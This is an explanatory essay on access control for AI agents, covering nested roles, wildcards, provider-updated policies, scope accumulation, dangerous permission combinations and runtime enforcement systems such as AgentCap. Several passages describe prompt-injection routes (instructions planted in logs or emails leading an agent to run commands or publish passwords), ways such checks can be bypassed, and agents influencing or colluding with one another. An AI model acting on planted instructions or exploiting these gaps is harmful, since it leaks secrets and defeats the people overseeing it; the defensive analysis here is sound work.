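Microsoft's directory service, Entra, has a version of this problem that is specific to AI agents. Each agent gets an account, called an agent identity, from a template called a blueprint. An administrator can approve a permission once for the blueprint. If the blueprint's developer has marked the relevant service as inheritable, every present and future agent identity from that blueprint receives the permission without a consent prompt, according to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*.

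Suppose the on-call company has created 12 agents from one blueprint, and one of them needs to post status updates. If the administrator approves that permission for the blueprint, the other 11 agents get it too, as will any agent created from the blueprint later. A review of a single agent might miss this, because neither Entra's admin pages nor Microsoft Graph lists inherited permissions under the agent identity. Those permissions appear only in the agent's tokens.

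### Two paths with different limits

Now suppose the company creates `checkout-lead`, a composite that contains `respond` on checkout only. It expands to six pairs. Checkout's faults often start in other services, so an engineer also adds `watch-all`, which contains `observe` on all 20 services. That is 40 pairs, two of which `checkout-lead` already had:

$$6 + 40 - 2 = 44$$

The limit to checkout is still in the definition, but it applies only to the route through `respond`. Expansion intersects the limits along each route and then takes the union of the routes, so a right that arrives by two routes gets the wider limit. Someone who reads "`respond`, checkout only" at the top of the definition could easily mistake it for a limit on the whole composite.

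`watch-all` adds 38 pairs because the engineer put it beside the limit to checkout. If it went inside `diagnose` instead, the limit would sit above it on the same route and `checkout-lead` would still expand to six pairs, but few people would notice the difference when reading the edit.

Time limits behave the same way. If the route through `respond` ends at 21:30 and the one through `watch-all` ends at 23:00, the agent can read checkout's logs until 23:00.

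Exclusions can also fail when another grant includes the excluded right. A role in Microsoft's Azure cloud can list `notActions`, which Azure subtracts from the actions the role allows. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a test in which one role excluded the right to delete a store of logs, but the user could delete it after receiving a second role that included the right. Azure adds up the permissions from all of a user's roles, so administrators who read `notActions` as a denial will expect protection that it doesn't provide.

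Kubernetes roles have no deny rules, so a narrow role can't restrict a wide one. This matters most when a company moves to roles from the older system of access policies, which often gave every service account full access. During the move, administrators can run both systems side by side, and the cluster then allows any request that either one allows. The new roles may look carefully limited, but they don't restrict anyone the old policy covers until an administrator turns that policy off.

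### Wildcards in a shared part

A composite defined by exclusion gains each new right as soon as it is created, and so does every composite that contains it. Wildcards have the same effect and are easier to overlook. Suppose `observe` contains `logs.*` instead of `logs.read`. The two are equivalent while `logs.read` is the only right that begins with `logs`. Then a developer accidentally logs customers' tokens, and the company creates `logs.delete` so that engineers can remove them. Every agent with `observe`, `diagnose` or `respond` can now delete logs, including the records of its own actions.

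Creating `logs.delete` adds it to any composite that contains `logs.*`, even though nobody edited the composite and the right didn't exist when someone wrote the wildcard. Kubernetes warns that a wildcard in a role automatically covers new resource types, subresources and actions. A Kubernetes rule can also list individual resources by name, but an empty list means every resource. An administrator who deletes the last name from the list could therefore widen the rule while trying to narrow it.

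Entra has a milder version of this problem. A developer can set a blueprint to pass on "all allowed" permissions for a service, and agent identities then inherit whatever an administrator later approves for the blueprint on that service. An administrator must still approve new permissions, whereas a Kubernetes wildcard needs no approval after the first.

### Roles that a provider maintains

The software's supplier controls some composites and can change their contents. Kubernetes 1.36, which completed the repair of `nodes/proxy`, automatically added the new permissions for pod lists, health and settings to the built-in role `system:kubelet-api-admin`. The cluster's central server uses this role to talk to the kubelets.

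The addition was harmless because the role already contained `nodes/proxy`, which the kubelet accepts in place of any of the three. The role's list of permissions became longer, but its holders couldn't do anything new. In the notation for footprints, adding a permission $p$ to a grant $G$ is harmless if

$$A(G \cup \{p\}) = A(G)$$

The same update would have failed this test on a role that held only `nodes/metrics`, because the role's holders would have gained access to pod lists, health and settings. Adding `nodes/proxy` to such a role would be much worse, because that single name would let a monitoring tool run commands in containers.

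Kubernetes restores any missing default permissions to its built-in roles each time the central server starts. This repairs accidental damage and keeps roles working after an upgrade, but it also undoes deliberate reductions unless the administrator has switched off automatic updates for that role.

A customer who uses an AWS managed policy and does nothing receives added permissions but may miss removals. AWS says it can add a permission by editing the policy in place, because an addition doesn't break anything. A removal might interrupt a customer's work, so AWS creates a new policy without the permission and marks the old one as deprecated. Customers can't edit managed policies themselves, and AWS says it is most likely to update them when it launches a new service or new operations.

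Kubernetes removed one right in a similar way. Before version 1.22, the `edit` and `admin` roles let their holders change certain records that direct network traffic, and those changes could bypass network restrictions. New clusters omit that access, but clusters upgraded from an older version keep it, so `edit` can grant different rights on two clusters that run the same version.

A provider can also add a right by mistake. For about eight and a half hours in December 2021, the policy for the role used by AWS's automated support systems included permission to read objects in S3, its file storage service. AWS (2021) reported that it had reversed the inadvertent change and that the permission couldn't have been used, because only a restricted group of support systems can take on the role and they have no function for reading S3 objects. The lack of such a function wouldn't stop an AI agent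 with a general tool, such as a shell, because the agent can write its own command to use a new right.

Some updates are so large that they are difficult to review. AWS added 125 permissions to the same support policy in a single update. These were for AWS's own troubleshooting, but a customer whose agents held a role that grew this much at once would struggle to check each addition.

### Rights added during a session

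An agent can collect rights even if every definition stays the same. Under the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a client can start with a few scopes and request more when it needs them. If a call fails for lack of permission, the server replies with the scopes that the call requires. The client should then request a token for those scopes together with all the scopes it has requested before. Let $R_n$ be the client's request after $n$ refusals, and let $C_{n+1}$ be the scopes in the next refusal:

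$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cup C_{n+1}$$

No step removes a scope, so the request never shrinks.

The rule exists because a server that asks only for the scopes each call needs can trap the client in an endless loop. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes this happening with the software company's own server. The client replaced its old scopes with the new ones instead of adding to them, so it could make the second call but not the first, and each attempt to recover one permission lost the other.

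On the night of the checkout slowdown, the on-call agent investigates checkout, then restarts search, then announces a payments outage. The first two jobs each need three right-service pairs, and the third needs one. If the agent keeps every pair it is granted, it ends the night with seven, although it never needed more than three at a time.

The surplus grows if the token lists rights and services separately to save space. The seven pairs involve five rights and three services, so the token would allow all 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. One of the eight extra pairs is `service.restart` on payments, which the delivery-note attack requires. The agent would get this right because it needed to restart search and to post about payments.

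Xu found little accumulation when a program acquired Google scopes step by step, but each test covered a single workflow. The agent accumulated its seven pairs because it kept the rights for one job when it moved to the next.

Composites make such rights harder to take back. The protocol requires servers to recognise that a broad scope implies narrower ones. If the on-call agent's token lists both `logs.read` and `respond`, deleting `logs.read` from the list doesn't remove the right, because `respond` still includes it. Software that cleans up old scopes has to expand the remaining names to check whether a right is gone.

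An agent also accumulates rights by connecting to more servers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) gives the example of a client with separate servers for files, a database, email and a shell. The model can use the tools of all four, so instructions hidden in an email could lead it to run a shell command. Each server may have sensible permissions, but no server controls how the model combines its tools with those of the others.

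### Comparing expanded sets before and after an edit

The most direct defence is to expand every affected grant under the old and new definitions and show the difference. If $E$ is the old expansion and $E'$ the new one, the rights that an edit adds to composite $c$ on services $S$ are

$$E'(c, S) \setminus E(c, S)$$

For the edit to `observe`, an ordinary comparison of the two files shows one added line. Suppose three agents hold the company's composites. The expanded comparison shows this:

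| Agent | Grant | Pairs before | Pairs after | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call agent | `respond` on all 20 services | 120 | 140 | `shell.exec` on 20 services |
| Helper | `diagnose` on checkout | 4 | 5 | `shell.exec` on checkout |
| Reporting agent | `observe` on all 20 services | 40 | 60 | `shell.exec` on 20 services |

One line gives the three agents 41 new pairs. The engineer wanted to unpack a log file, and could get the same result without a new right by changing the log-reading tool to open compressed files.

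The comparison also shows when an edit is safer than it looks. If the engineer moved `deployments.read` from `diagnose` to `observe`, both definitions would change, but `diagnose` and `respond` would expand to the same rights as before, and only the reporting agent would gain a right.

The software has to combine all of an agent's grants and apply any denials before it compares the agent's rights before and after the edit. An agent gains nothing on checkout from the edit if it already holds `shell.exec` there through another grant, or if it has a denial of `shell.exec`. If the software compared only the composites, it would report a gain in both cases.

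AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a commercial version, `CheckNoNewAccess`, which tests whether an edited policy grants new access compared with a reference policy, such as the existing version. AWS charges for each check. In Kubernetes, the command `kubectl auth reconcile` can preview the changes a file of roles would make. By default, applying the file adds missing permissions but leaves extra ones in place, so a right that an engineer deletes from the file stays in the cluster unless they add a separate option to the command.

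The computation is trivial for the on-call company, but keeping a complete record of who holds what is harder. A supplier's update bypasses the company's editing process, so the company also has to store the last expansion and compare it with the new one after every upgrade. For agents in Entra, the company would have to include inherited permissions, which it could find by reading the blueprint's settings and approvals or by inspecting tokens.

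The comparison can still mislead, because it covers only the listed rights and not everything they make possible. It would have reported three new permissions in the kubelet role, although the footprint hadn't changed. Missing a real increase is more dangerous. A holder of the Kubernetes `edit` role can run programs under any service account in the same namespace (a named section of a cluster). If an administrator gives one of those accounts a new right, every holder of `edit` can use it, but the comparison shows no change because the rules in `edit` are the same.

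### Requiring approval for gains

A company can let engineers remove rights freely but require a second person to approve any edit that would give an agent a new one. For the edit to `observe`, the reviewer would see the table above instead of the single line. The owners of the affected services are probably the best reviewers. The payments team, for example, has more reason than the author of `observe` to care who can run commands on its machines.

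Approval slows down urgent work. If an agent needs `shell.exec` on checkout during an outage, the administrator should be able to grant that one right by name for an hour, without changing a composite. Otherwise people will learn to edit the shared definition because it is the quickest fix. A person who has to approve 125 additions in a large update may approve them all unread. Software can help by listing rights that change something before rights that only read.

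In Kubernetes, an administrator can't edit an existing role assignment to refer to a different role. They have to delete the assignment and create a new one, so that somebody reconsiders the full list of people and programs that will receive the role. But someone can change the rights in the role itself, which affects everyone and everything on that list, without going through this step.

In Entra, a developer can make a permission non-inheritable, so that an administrator must decide again for each installation. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that performs sensitive operations for a small team, where the repeated work is acceptable. The same guidance generally recommends making required permissions inheritable, because approving them separately for every agent takes effort.

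### Shallower composites and separate namespaces

If the company banned nesting, as AT Protocol apparently does, adding `shell.exec` to `observe` would not affect `diagnose` or `respond`. Only the reporting agent would receive the new right, so the edit would add 20 pairs instead of 41. However, engineers would have to repeat every intended change in all three definitions.

Limiting nesting depth helps much less. Suppose the company let a composite include another composite only if that one contained only primitive rights. `respond` could no longer include `diagnose`, but it could include `observe` directly and list its other four rights. The edit to `observe` would still affect all three composites. The limit makes definitions easier to read, which may prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't stop a mistake in one composite from spreading to the others that include it.

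The Kubernetes add-on KubeVirt lets administrators opt out of nesting. Its `Manual` setting leaves the standard Kubernetes roles unchanged, so administrators have to assign KubeVirt's own roles to each person or program that needs them. This is more work, but installing KubeVirt no longer gives virtual machine permissions to everyone with the `edit` role.

Restricting a composite to its own namespace, as AT Protocol does, would help the on-call company only if it reorganised its names. It could put the harmless read rights under `read` and `shell.exec` under `admin`, then require `observe` to stay within `read`. The software would then reject the engineer's edit immediately. But `respond` needs rights from several groups, so it would have to sit above them, where the rule wouldn't protect it. Renaming rights also breaks every token and definition that uses the old names. And the rule checks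 only names, so it would allow `read.metrics` even if it had a hidden dependency on `nodes/proxy`.

### Ceilings

A ceiling is a set of rights that a grant can't exceed, whatever its composites expand to. If $M$ is the ceiling, the agent receives $E(c, S) \cap M$. With a ceiling of the original six rights, the edit to `observe` would give the on-call agent nothing new. A ceiling on services also fixes the two-path trap. If the company limits the whole `checkout-lead` grant to checkout, the grant shrinks from 44 pairs back to six, because the limit applies to every path.

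Microsoft limits agent identities in Entra by blocking particular permissions. In *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), Compass Security tried to assign agent identities 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. It blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All`, for example, but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which still permits sensitive changes to applications. Compass Security also found no restrictions on the Azure roles that agent identities could hold, including `Owner`.

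A list of blocked permissions has the same weakness as any other exclusion, so the on-call company would do better to list the permissions agents may hold. However, forgetting to list a permission could delay the response to an outage.

The software should also reject an edit that would exceed the ceiling rather than silently ignore the excess. Suppose `observe` contains `shell.exec`, but the ceiling keeps it from taking effect. If an administrator later raises the ceiling so that one emergency agent can use `shell.exec`, every agent under that ceiling with `observe`, `diagnose` or `respond` also receives it.

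### Pinned versions

A grant can refer to a fixed version of a composite, such as `observe` version 3. The engineer's edit then creates version 4, and existing agents keep version 3 until someone moves them. The company has to fix the versions of the inner composites too, because `respond` version 5 can still change without notice if it includes "the latest `diagnose`". When the versions are fixed at every level, an intended change to `observe` also requires new versions of `diagnose` and `respond`, so the company loses much of the convenience of nesting.

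Pinning the text of a definition doesn't stop wildcards from adding rights. If version 3 of `observe` contains `logs.*` and the company later creates `logs.delete`, version 3 will include the new right even though its text hasn't changed. To prevent this, the company has to save the expanded list of rights with each version.

The main disadvantage of pinning is that it delays removals as well as additions, as an expanded token does. Pinning only the upper limit is safer because removals still apply at once.

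Switching off automatic updates for a built-in Kubernetes role is a kind of pinning. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may stop working if its roles lack permissions that a new version needs, so a company that pins a role has to read the changes in every release itself. That is probably not worth doing for a role that the cluster's own components use, such as `system:kubelet-api-admin`. It is more reasonable to give agents composites that the company controls instead of built-in roles.

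### Expiring unused rights

None of these checks removes a surplus right that everyone approved long ago. To remove such rights, the company can record when each agent last used each right and withdraw any that have gone unused for, say, 90 days. If the right comes from a composite, the software can't delete it from the composite's definition without affecting other agents that use it, so it has to deny the right to that one agent or give the agent a smaller composite.

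Rarely used rights are sometimes the most important. An agent might go six months without restarting payments and then need to do it within a minute. The company could exempt such rights from automatic expiry and have a person review them, or let the on-call engineer restore them quickly. Regular use doesn't prove that a right is necessary. The operations assistant in the PRISM study regularly used its terminal but did just as well without it.

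Rights that an agent picks up during a session should expire much sooner, preferably when the job ends. Semgrep proposes that agents request authority for each task instead of each session, with an expiry time and a list of resources. In the three jobs after the checkout slowdown, the agent would then hold at most three pairs at once instead of seven. It would have to request permission more often, and overlapping jobs would need separate tokens to avoid the loop that WunderGraph found. The narrower grants also protect nothing until servers refuse calls that lack the new permissions. During the middle stage of Semgrep's migration plan, those calls still work under the client's old, broad authority.

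## Rights that are safe apart and dangerous together

An agent can hold exactly the rights an administrator approved and still be able to do something nobody would have approved. For example, the company's `respond` composite contains both `config.read` and `status.post`, the combination the checkout helper acquired from its two parents. Each right is reasonable for an on-call agent, but an agent with both can publish a password from a service's settings, either by following an instruction planted in a log entry or by pasting too much into an outage notice.

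The problem appears when rights are considered two at a time. A composite with $n$ rights contains $n(n-1)/2$ combinations of two. On one service, the company's composites compare as follows:

| Composite | Rights | Combinations of two rights | Combinations that join private reading with public posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `observe` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `diagnose` | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| `respond` | 6 | 15 | 2 |

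The two dangerous combinations are `logs.read` with `status.post` and `config.read` with `status.post`. Suppose one engineer puts `config.read` into `diagnose`, which gives agents no way to publish anything. Later, a second engineer builds `respond` and adds `status.post` for short outage notices. Each decision makes sense by itself. The expansion of `respond` correctly lists both rights, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous together.

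The company therefore has to write down the forbidden combinations, which are sets of rights that an agent may hold separately but not together.

### Separation of duty

Offices have long used a similar rule against fraud. One clerk enters a supplier's invoice and another approves the payment, so stealing money takes two dishonest people. Security researchers call this separation of duty. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of how agent systems distribute authority, cites a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson for the classical version.

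Role-based systems usually offer two forms of separation. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both but can't use them in the same session. At the on-call company, a static rule would prevent any agent from receiving all of `respond`, while a dynamic rule would let one agent investigate in one session and post in another.

A third form depends on what has already happened. For example, a manager may approve any payment except one she entered herself. Her permissions are the same for every payment, so a list of permissions can't express the rule. *AuthorityLens* credits Sandhu (1988) and Simon and Zurko (1997) with showing that separation can depend on history and on the structure of the task.

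*L3M* (2026) describes agent software with some of these separations built in. An agent can give rights to its child agents but never to itself, and only a human can approve certain reusable procedures. Developers can add further splits. For example, one agent can build a program but not run it, while a second can run it but not change it. The second agent identifies the program by a fingerprint of its exact contents. An attacker who misleads only one of the agents can't both change the program and run it.

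Separating rights gives no protection if the agent can do the same things another way. *AuthorityLens* gives the example of the coding agent OpenCode, whose Plan mode blocks the built-in editing tool but still lets the agent run shell commands and delegate work. Similarly, separating `config.read` from `status.post` wouldn't help if the agent also held `shell.exec`, which could probably do both.

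Separating rights also gives weaker protection between agents than between people. A dishonest clerk has to find a willing accomplice, but a misled agent can mislead another with an ordinary message, as the checkout helper could mislead the on-call agent.

### A proof that safe agents can be unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises the problem by modelling capabilities as points in a directed hypergraph. An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points and works only if all of them are present, whereas an arrow in an ordinary graph starts from just one. In Spera's example, a travel assistant can find the best price only once it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

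"Capability" is broader here than a permission, since it can also mean an ability or an outcome. Let $A$ be the capabilities an agent starts with. Its closure, $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything it can reach by applying the arrows until nothing new appears. If $F$ is the set of forbidden outcomes, the agent is safe when

$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset$$

The smallest example has three points and one arrow. In the on-call company, $u_1$ could be `config.read`, $u_2$ could be `status.post`, and $f$ could be a published password. The arrow leads from $u_1$ and $u_2$ together to $f$:

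$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) &= \{u_1\} \\
\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) &= \{u_2\} \\
\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) &= \{u_1, u_2, f\}
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent with only $u_1$ is safe, and so is one with only $u_2$, but together they can reach $f$. This example is enough to prove that combining two safe sets of rights can give an unsafe one.

It can't happen in an ordinary graph. Any point that two agents can reach together lies at the end of a path, and the path starts from a single point that one of them already had. That agent could have reached the end alone, so

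$$\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B) = \mathrm{cl}(A) \cup \mathrm{cl}(B)$$

The company's graph of composites is an ordinary graph, because holding `respond` alone grants each of its rights. Expanding two composites together therefore gives only the rights they give separately, so even perfect expansion software would never find $f$.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying fact is old. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. Spera's practical point is that a company that approves each agent separately has no guarantee that the agents are safe together. That is correct, although the theorem shows only that some safe sets become unsafe when combined, not that most do.

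### How hard the check is

The closure is quick to compute, taking time proportional to $n + mk$ for $n$ capabilities and $m$ arrows with at most $k$ starting points each. To test a group of agents, the company can pool their capabilities and compute one closure.

Spera also defines minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. The company could therefore list the sets in advance and check each new group's pooled capabilities against the list.

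Software can quickly check whether a given set of rights is minimal and unsafe by computing the set's closure, then computing it again with each member removed in turn. A set with ten members needs only 11 computations. The paper says this problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. That claim is wrong unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Listing every minimal unsafe set is hard because there can be so many. If an attack has 20 steps, and either of two rights is enough for each step, more than a million sets of starting rights are minimal and unsafe.

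Two of the paper's other mathematical claims also have problems. Spera claims that a new capability adds less as the existing set grows, a property called submodularity, and uses this to guarantee that acquiring capabilities greedily, one at a time, works reasonably well. The three-point example contradicts this, because $u_2$ adds only itself to an empty set but adds both itself and $f$ once $u_1$ is present. Spera also claims that detecting whether any capability emerges from a combination is P-complete, meaning among the hardest problems that have fast solutions, but the proof covers only whether one named capability emerges. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

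A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), repeats the coNP claim but has a useful practical idea. It translates the arrows into Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. The company's rule would be:

$$\mathrm{has}(\texttt{config.read}) \wedge \mathrm{has}(\texttt{status.post}) \Rightarrow \mathrm{forbidden}$$

Database methods can then update the answer after a small change without recomputing it from scratch. They can also trace a forbidden outcome back to the rights that produced it, so a reviewer would see "`config.read` with `status.post`" instead of a refusal with no explanation.

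### What the model assumes

The calculation is reliable only if somebody has written down every dangerous combination. If nobody at the company knows that settings files contain passwords, the hypergraph has no arrow to $f$, and the closure looks safe. The model also leaves out order and time, so an agent that gains a capability keeps it forever.

The biggest difficulty is that Spera pools everything the agents have, as if they shared it all. The on-call company needs some agent to read settings and some agent to post notices, so its agents as a group can always reach $f$. The test would give this result even if the two agents had no way to communicate.

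Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks contained at least one step with several inputs. This suggests that ordinary graphs often misrepresent what agents do. Most of these steps are presumably as harmless as comparing flight and hotel prices, so the figure doesn't measure how often safe agents become dangerous together. It also relies partly on an automatic labelling rule, and checks on two further benchmarks were still pending.

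### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds the missing information about which agents can influence each other. The paper draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read. If two agents can exchange messages directly, it draws arrows both ways, because even a simple handover of work can bring back a reply with planted instructions.

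An arrow stays in the graph only if the two agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between actions on two different resources is

$$d(a,b) = \max(F_a, F_b) \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Here $F_a$ and $F_b$ are sensitivity scores from 1 to 2. $D$ is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", which is unrelated to PRISM's measure of the same name.

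The paper then looks for three kinds of collusion, none of which requires the agents to intend harm:

- One agent can approve access that a second agent will use, and can also influence that second agent.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- Agents linked by influence can together reach two areas that company policy keeps apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it has no such collusion, policy explicitly permits every arrow, and no agent's reach is too wide. An agent's reach includes the actions of every agent it can influence.

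The second kind of collusion is easy to miss in an ordinary review. In Parisel's invented example, one agent writes evidence into a queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release something the first agent wants. Both agents stay within their own limits. The on-call company would have the same weakness if one agent requested `config.read` and a second approved the request after reading the first one's explanation, even if the second agent had no access to any settings.

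The distance measure works less well for the company's own problem. Suppose the organisation has three levels above the resources: the company, its online services, and each individual service. Checkout's settings and its status page are then at most $2 \times 2^{-5} = 0.0625$ apart. Parisel's example allows one agent a distance of 0.5, so an isolated agent with `respond` on checkout would pass. The rule about separated areas wouldn't stop it either, because it applies only to groups of two or more agents.

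A stricter limit wouldn't solve this. If the settings are checkout's most sensitive resource, they are as far from its logs as from its status page, so any limit that blocked `respond` would also block `diagnose`. The settings of checkout and payments would be four times as far apart, although reading both is arguably less dangerous than reading one and publishing it. Parisel does say that the distance measures organisational spread, not severity.

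### Whether least privilege is enough

Parisel argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because it covers the permissions of only one identity at a time, while agents can combine permissions and approve each other's access. A defender of least privilege could reply that a proper privilege policy has always needed to forbid certain combinations of permissions. Role-based systems have supported such rules for decades, as Parisel's survey of earlier work mentions, and the paper's list of areas that must stay apart is a policy of this kind.

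For a single agent, the reply is mostly right. The checkout investigation doesn't need `status.post`, so a grant fitted to that task would leave it out and no dangerous combination would arise. But if an engineer asks the agent to find the fault and then announce it, the task needs both rights, and a grant fitted to it would include both. The company then has to add a separate rule or divide the task.

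Parisel's case is stronger when there are several agents. Even if the company forbids any one agent to hold both rights, it can still give `config.read` to one agent and `status.post` to another that reads the first one's messages. Each grant is as small as possible and breaks no rule. A privilege policy could cover this too, but it would need a record of which agents can influence which, and ordinary permission reviews don't produce one.

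The claim therefore holds against least privilege applied to each agent separately. It doesn't show that access control needs a new foundation. Parisel is more modest in the conclusion than in the opening, calling least autonomy "complementary" and least privilege still necessary. The paper also includes no test on a real organisation.

### AgentCap's checks before each call

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that enforces forbidden combinations while agents work. AgentCap sits between an agent and its tools, and the agent starts without standing permissions. For each tool call, the agent requests a right and declares a purpose. AgentCap issues the right only if the request passes seven checks:

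1. AgentCap hasn't confined the agent to a sandbox for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested right exists in the company's catalogue.
3. Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come solely from untrusted content.
4. The declared purpose is one that the policy allows for this right.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any other rights that the policy requires first.
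7. The new right wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with rights the agent already holds in the session.

The agent receives a signed token for one action on one resource. In a sample banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. An agent can pass a right to a helper, but only in a narrower form.

The fourth check relies on a purpose that the model supplies, so it doesn't prove that the purpose is the real one. The third check is more useful against prompt injection. If a planted document tells the agent to pay a stranger, AgentCap blocks the payment because the stranger's account number appears only in untrusted text. The payment can go ahead if the user's request contains the same number.

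The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each suspicious event, including each refused request. Three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. By default, the agent loses its rights to write after the second refusal and goes into the sandbox after the third. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so after one refusal an agent needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8, the score that the sample policy requires for sending money. An attacker might plant text that makes the on-call agent request forbidden rights three times, which would disable it during an outage.

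### Gaps in the combination rule

To use the seventh check, the on-call company could put `logs.read` and `config.read` in a group called `private_read`, put `status.post` in `public_post`, and write:

```
deny_combination no_publishing {
  private_read + public_post
}
```

An agent that held `config.read` couldn't then get `status.post`, and vice versa. But the rule covers only tokens that the agent holds at the same time in one session. If the token for `config.read` expires after 30 seconds, the agent can request `status.post` a minute later. The password is still in the model's input, so the agent can publish it. The check on sensitive details doesn't reliably prevent this, because it tests whether a value comes from a trusted source, not whether the value is secret.

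Rules with three or more groups forbid more than they appear to. Suppose the company would let an agent hold any two of `logs.read`, `config.read` and `status.post`, but not all three. It might reason that an agent that never reads customers' text is harder to mislead. Suresh and Gao's software turns a three-group rule into a ban on every pair. This ban would include `logs.read` with `config.read`, so no agent could hold `diagnose`.

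### Checking the policy before deployment

AgentCap can also analyse a policy before any agent uses it. The analyser sorts every pair of rights into permitted and prohibited, and finds the largest set of rights an agent could hold at once. It reports any permitted combination that lets an agent both read sensitive data and use an outside channel, and any listed job that the rules make impossible.

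For the six rights in `respond`, the company's rule would prohibit two of the 15 possible pairs. An agent could hold at most five of the rights at once, by giving up `status.post`. If the company had listed "investigate and announce" as a job that needs all six, the analyser would report the job as impossible.

Suresh and Gao ran the analyser on two policies:

| Policy | Rights | Combinations of two | Prohibited |
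|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Banking | 11 | 55 | 9 |

Neither policy let an agent both read sensitive data and communicate externally. In the customer-service policy, the analyser found that no agent could ever obtain `delete_customer`, because the rules on prerequisites and forbidden combinations contradicted each other. The on-call company could easily make the same mistake. If it required agents to hold `logs.read` before they could post, so that they would check the facts first, but also forbade holding both rights, no agent could post. After Suresh and Gao corrected a similar problem in the banking policy, all six of its listed jobs were possible.

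The analyser compares only two rights at a time, so it can miss a danger that arises only when three are combined. It also depends on correct labels. If nobody had marked `config.read` as sensitive, the analyser would have found one dangerous combination in `respond` instead of two.

### What AgentCap's test results show

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. They also measured how many tasks agents completed when there was no attack:

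| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Change in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | −5.9 points |

Successful attacks fall sharply in every row. The effect on clean tasks is harder to judge because AgentDojo had only 97 of them and InjecAgent 51, so each change represents between three and seven tasks. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and another run might change those figures noticeably.

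AgentCap's policies were written by hand, using the benchmarks' tools and the descriptions of their legitimate tasks. The policies were fixed before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, which makes the comparison fairer. But a company can't write a policy around requests that its staff haven't made yet. The advantage of knowing the tasks beforehand also affects a comparison with Progent, whose rules a model generated for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78.35% of attack-free AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent.

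Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only tried to get the model to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used details that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through fields nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The benchmark results don't show how much the combination rule contributed, because all seven checks were active and Suresh and Gao didn't repeat the tests without that rule. The check on where payment details come from could account for much of the effect. The only separate evidence for the rule is a small prepared scenario in which AgentCap blocked both forbidden combinations that an agent attempted. This confirms that the rule works as written, but two attempts are too few to show much about how useful it would be in practice.

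### Rules about order

A rule against holding certain rights together ignores the order in which an agent uses them. If the on-call agent posts a notice and then reads checkout's settings, the notice can't contain the password. The combination is dangerous only when the agent reads the settings first, but the rule forbids both orders.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes rules on sequences instead. For every ordered pair of tools, a policy allows, denies or audits use of the second after the first. Their example of a dangerous sequence is reading a file and then sending an email. The on-call company could deny `status.post` after `config.read` and allow the reverse order. The rule has to cover every later call in the session, or the agent could fetch a harmless metric in between and then post. Acharya and Gupta haven't implemented or tested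 the design.

*Sapien* (2026) presents a language for writing policies about longer sequences of calls. A policy describes the permitted sequences, and the software allows a call only if the calls so far, including that one, could be the start of a permitted sequence. If $P$ stands for posting and $R$ for reading private data, the pattern $P^*R^*$ allows any number of posts followed by any number of reads. An agent can therefore make the calls $PPR$ but can't then post again. A policy can also refer to earlier values, for example to let an agent restart only a service whose logs it has read. Some conditions are written in plain language and rely on a model's judgement, so they could fail as other model judgements do.

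*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar rules earlier, while the model is writing its request. Its system, Agent-C, steers the model towards compliant calls. One version backtracks when the model starts a forbidden call, and another does not need to.

Sometimes only a sequence rule works. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to diagnose a failed software release. The agent has permission to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to a version. The policy forbids sending traffic to an unreviewed version. A safe run and an unsafe run can use the same permissions and differ only in whether the review came before the traffic, so a ban on holding those permissions together would stop both.

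Applied to `config.read` and `status.post`, the two kinds of rule give these results:

| What happens | Rule on holding both, as in AgentCap | Rule against posting after reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads settings and then posts while both tokens are valid | Refused | Refused |
| The agent posts and then reads settings while both tokens are valid | Refused | Allowed |
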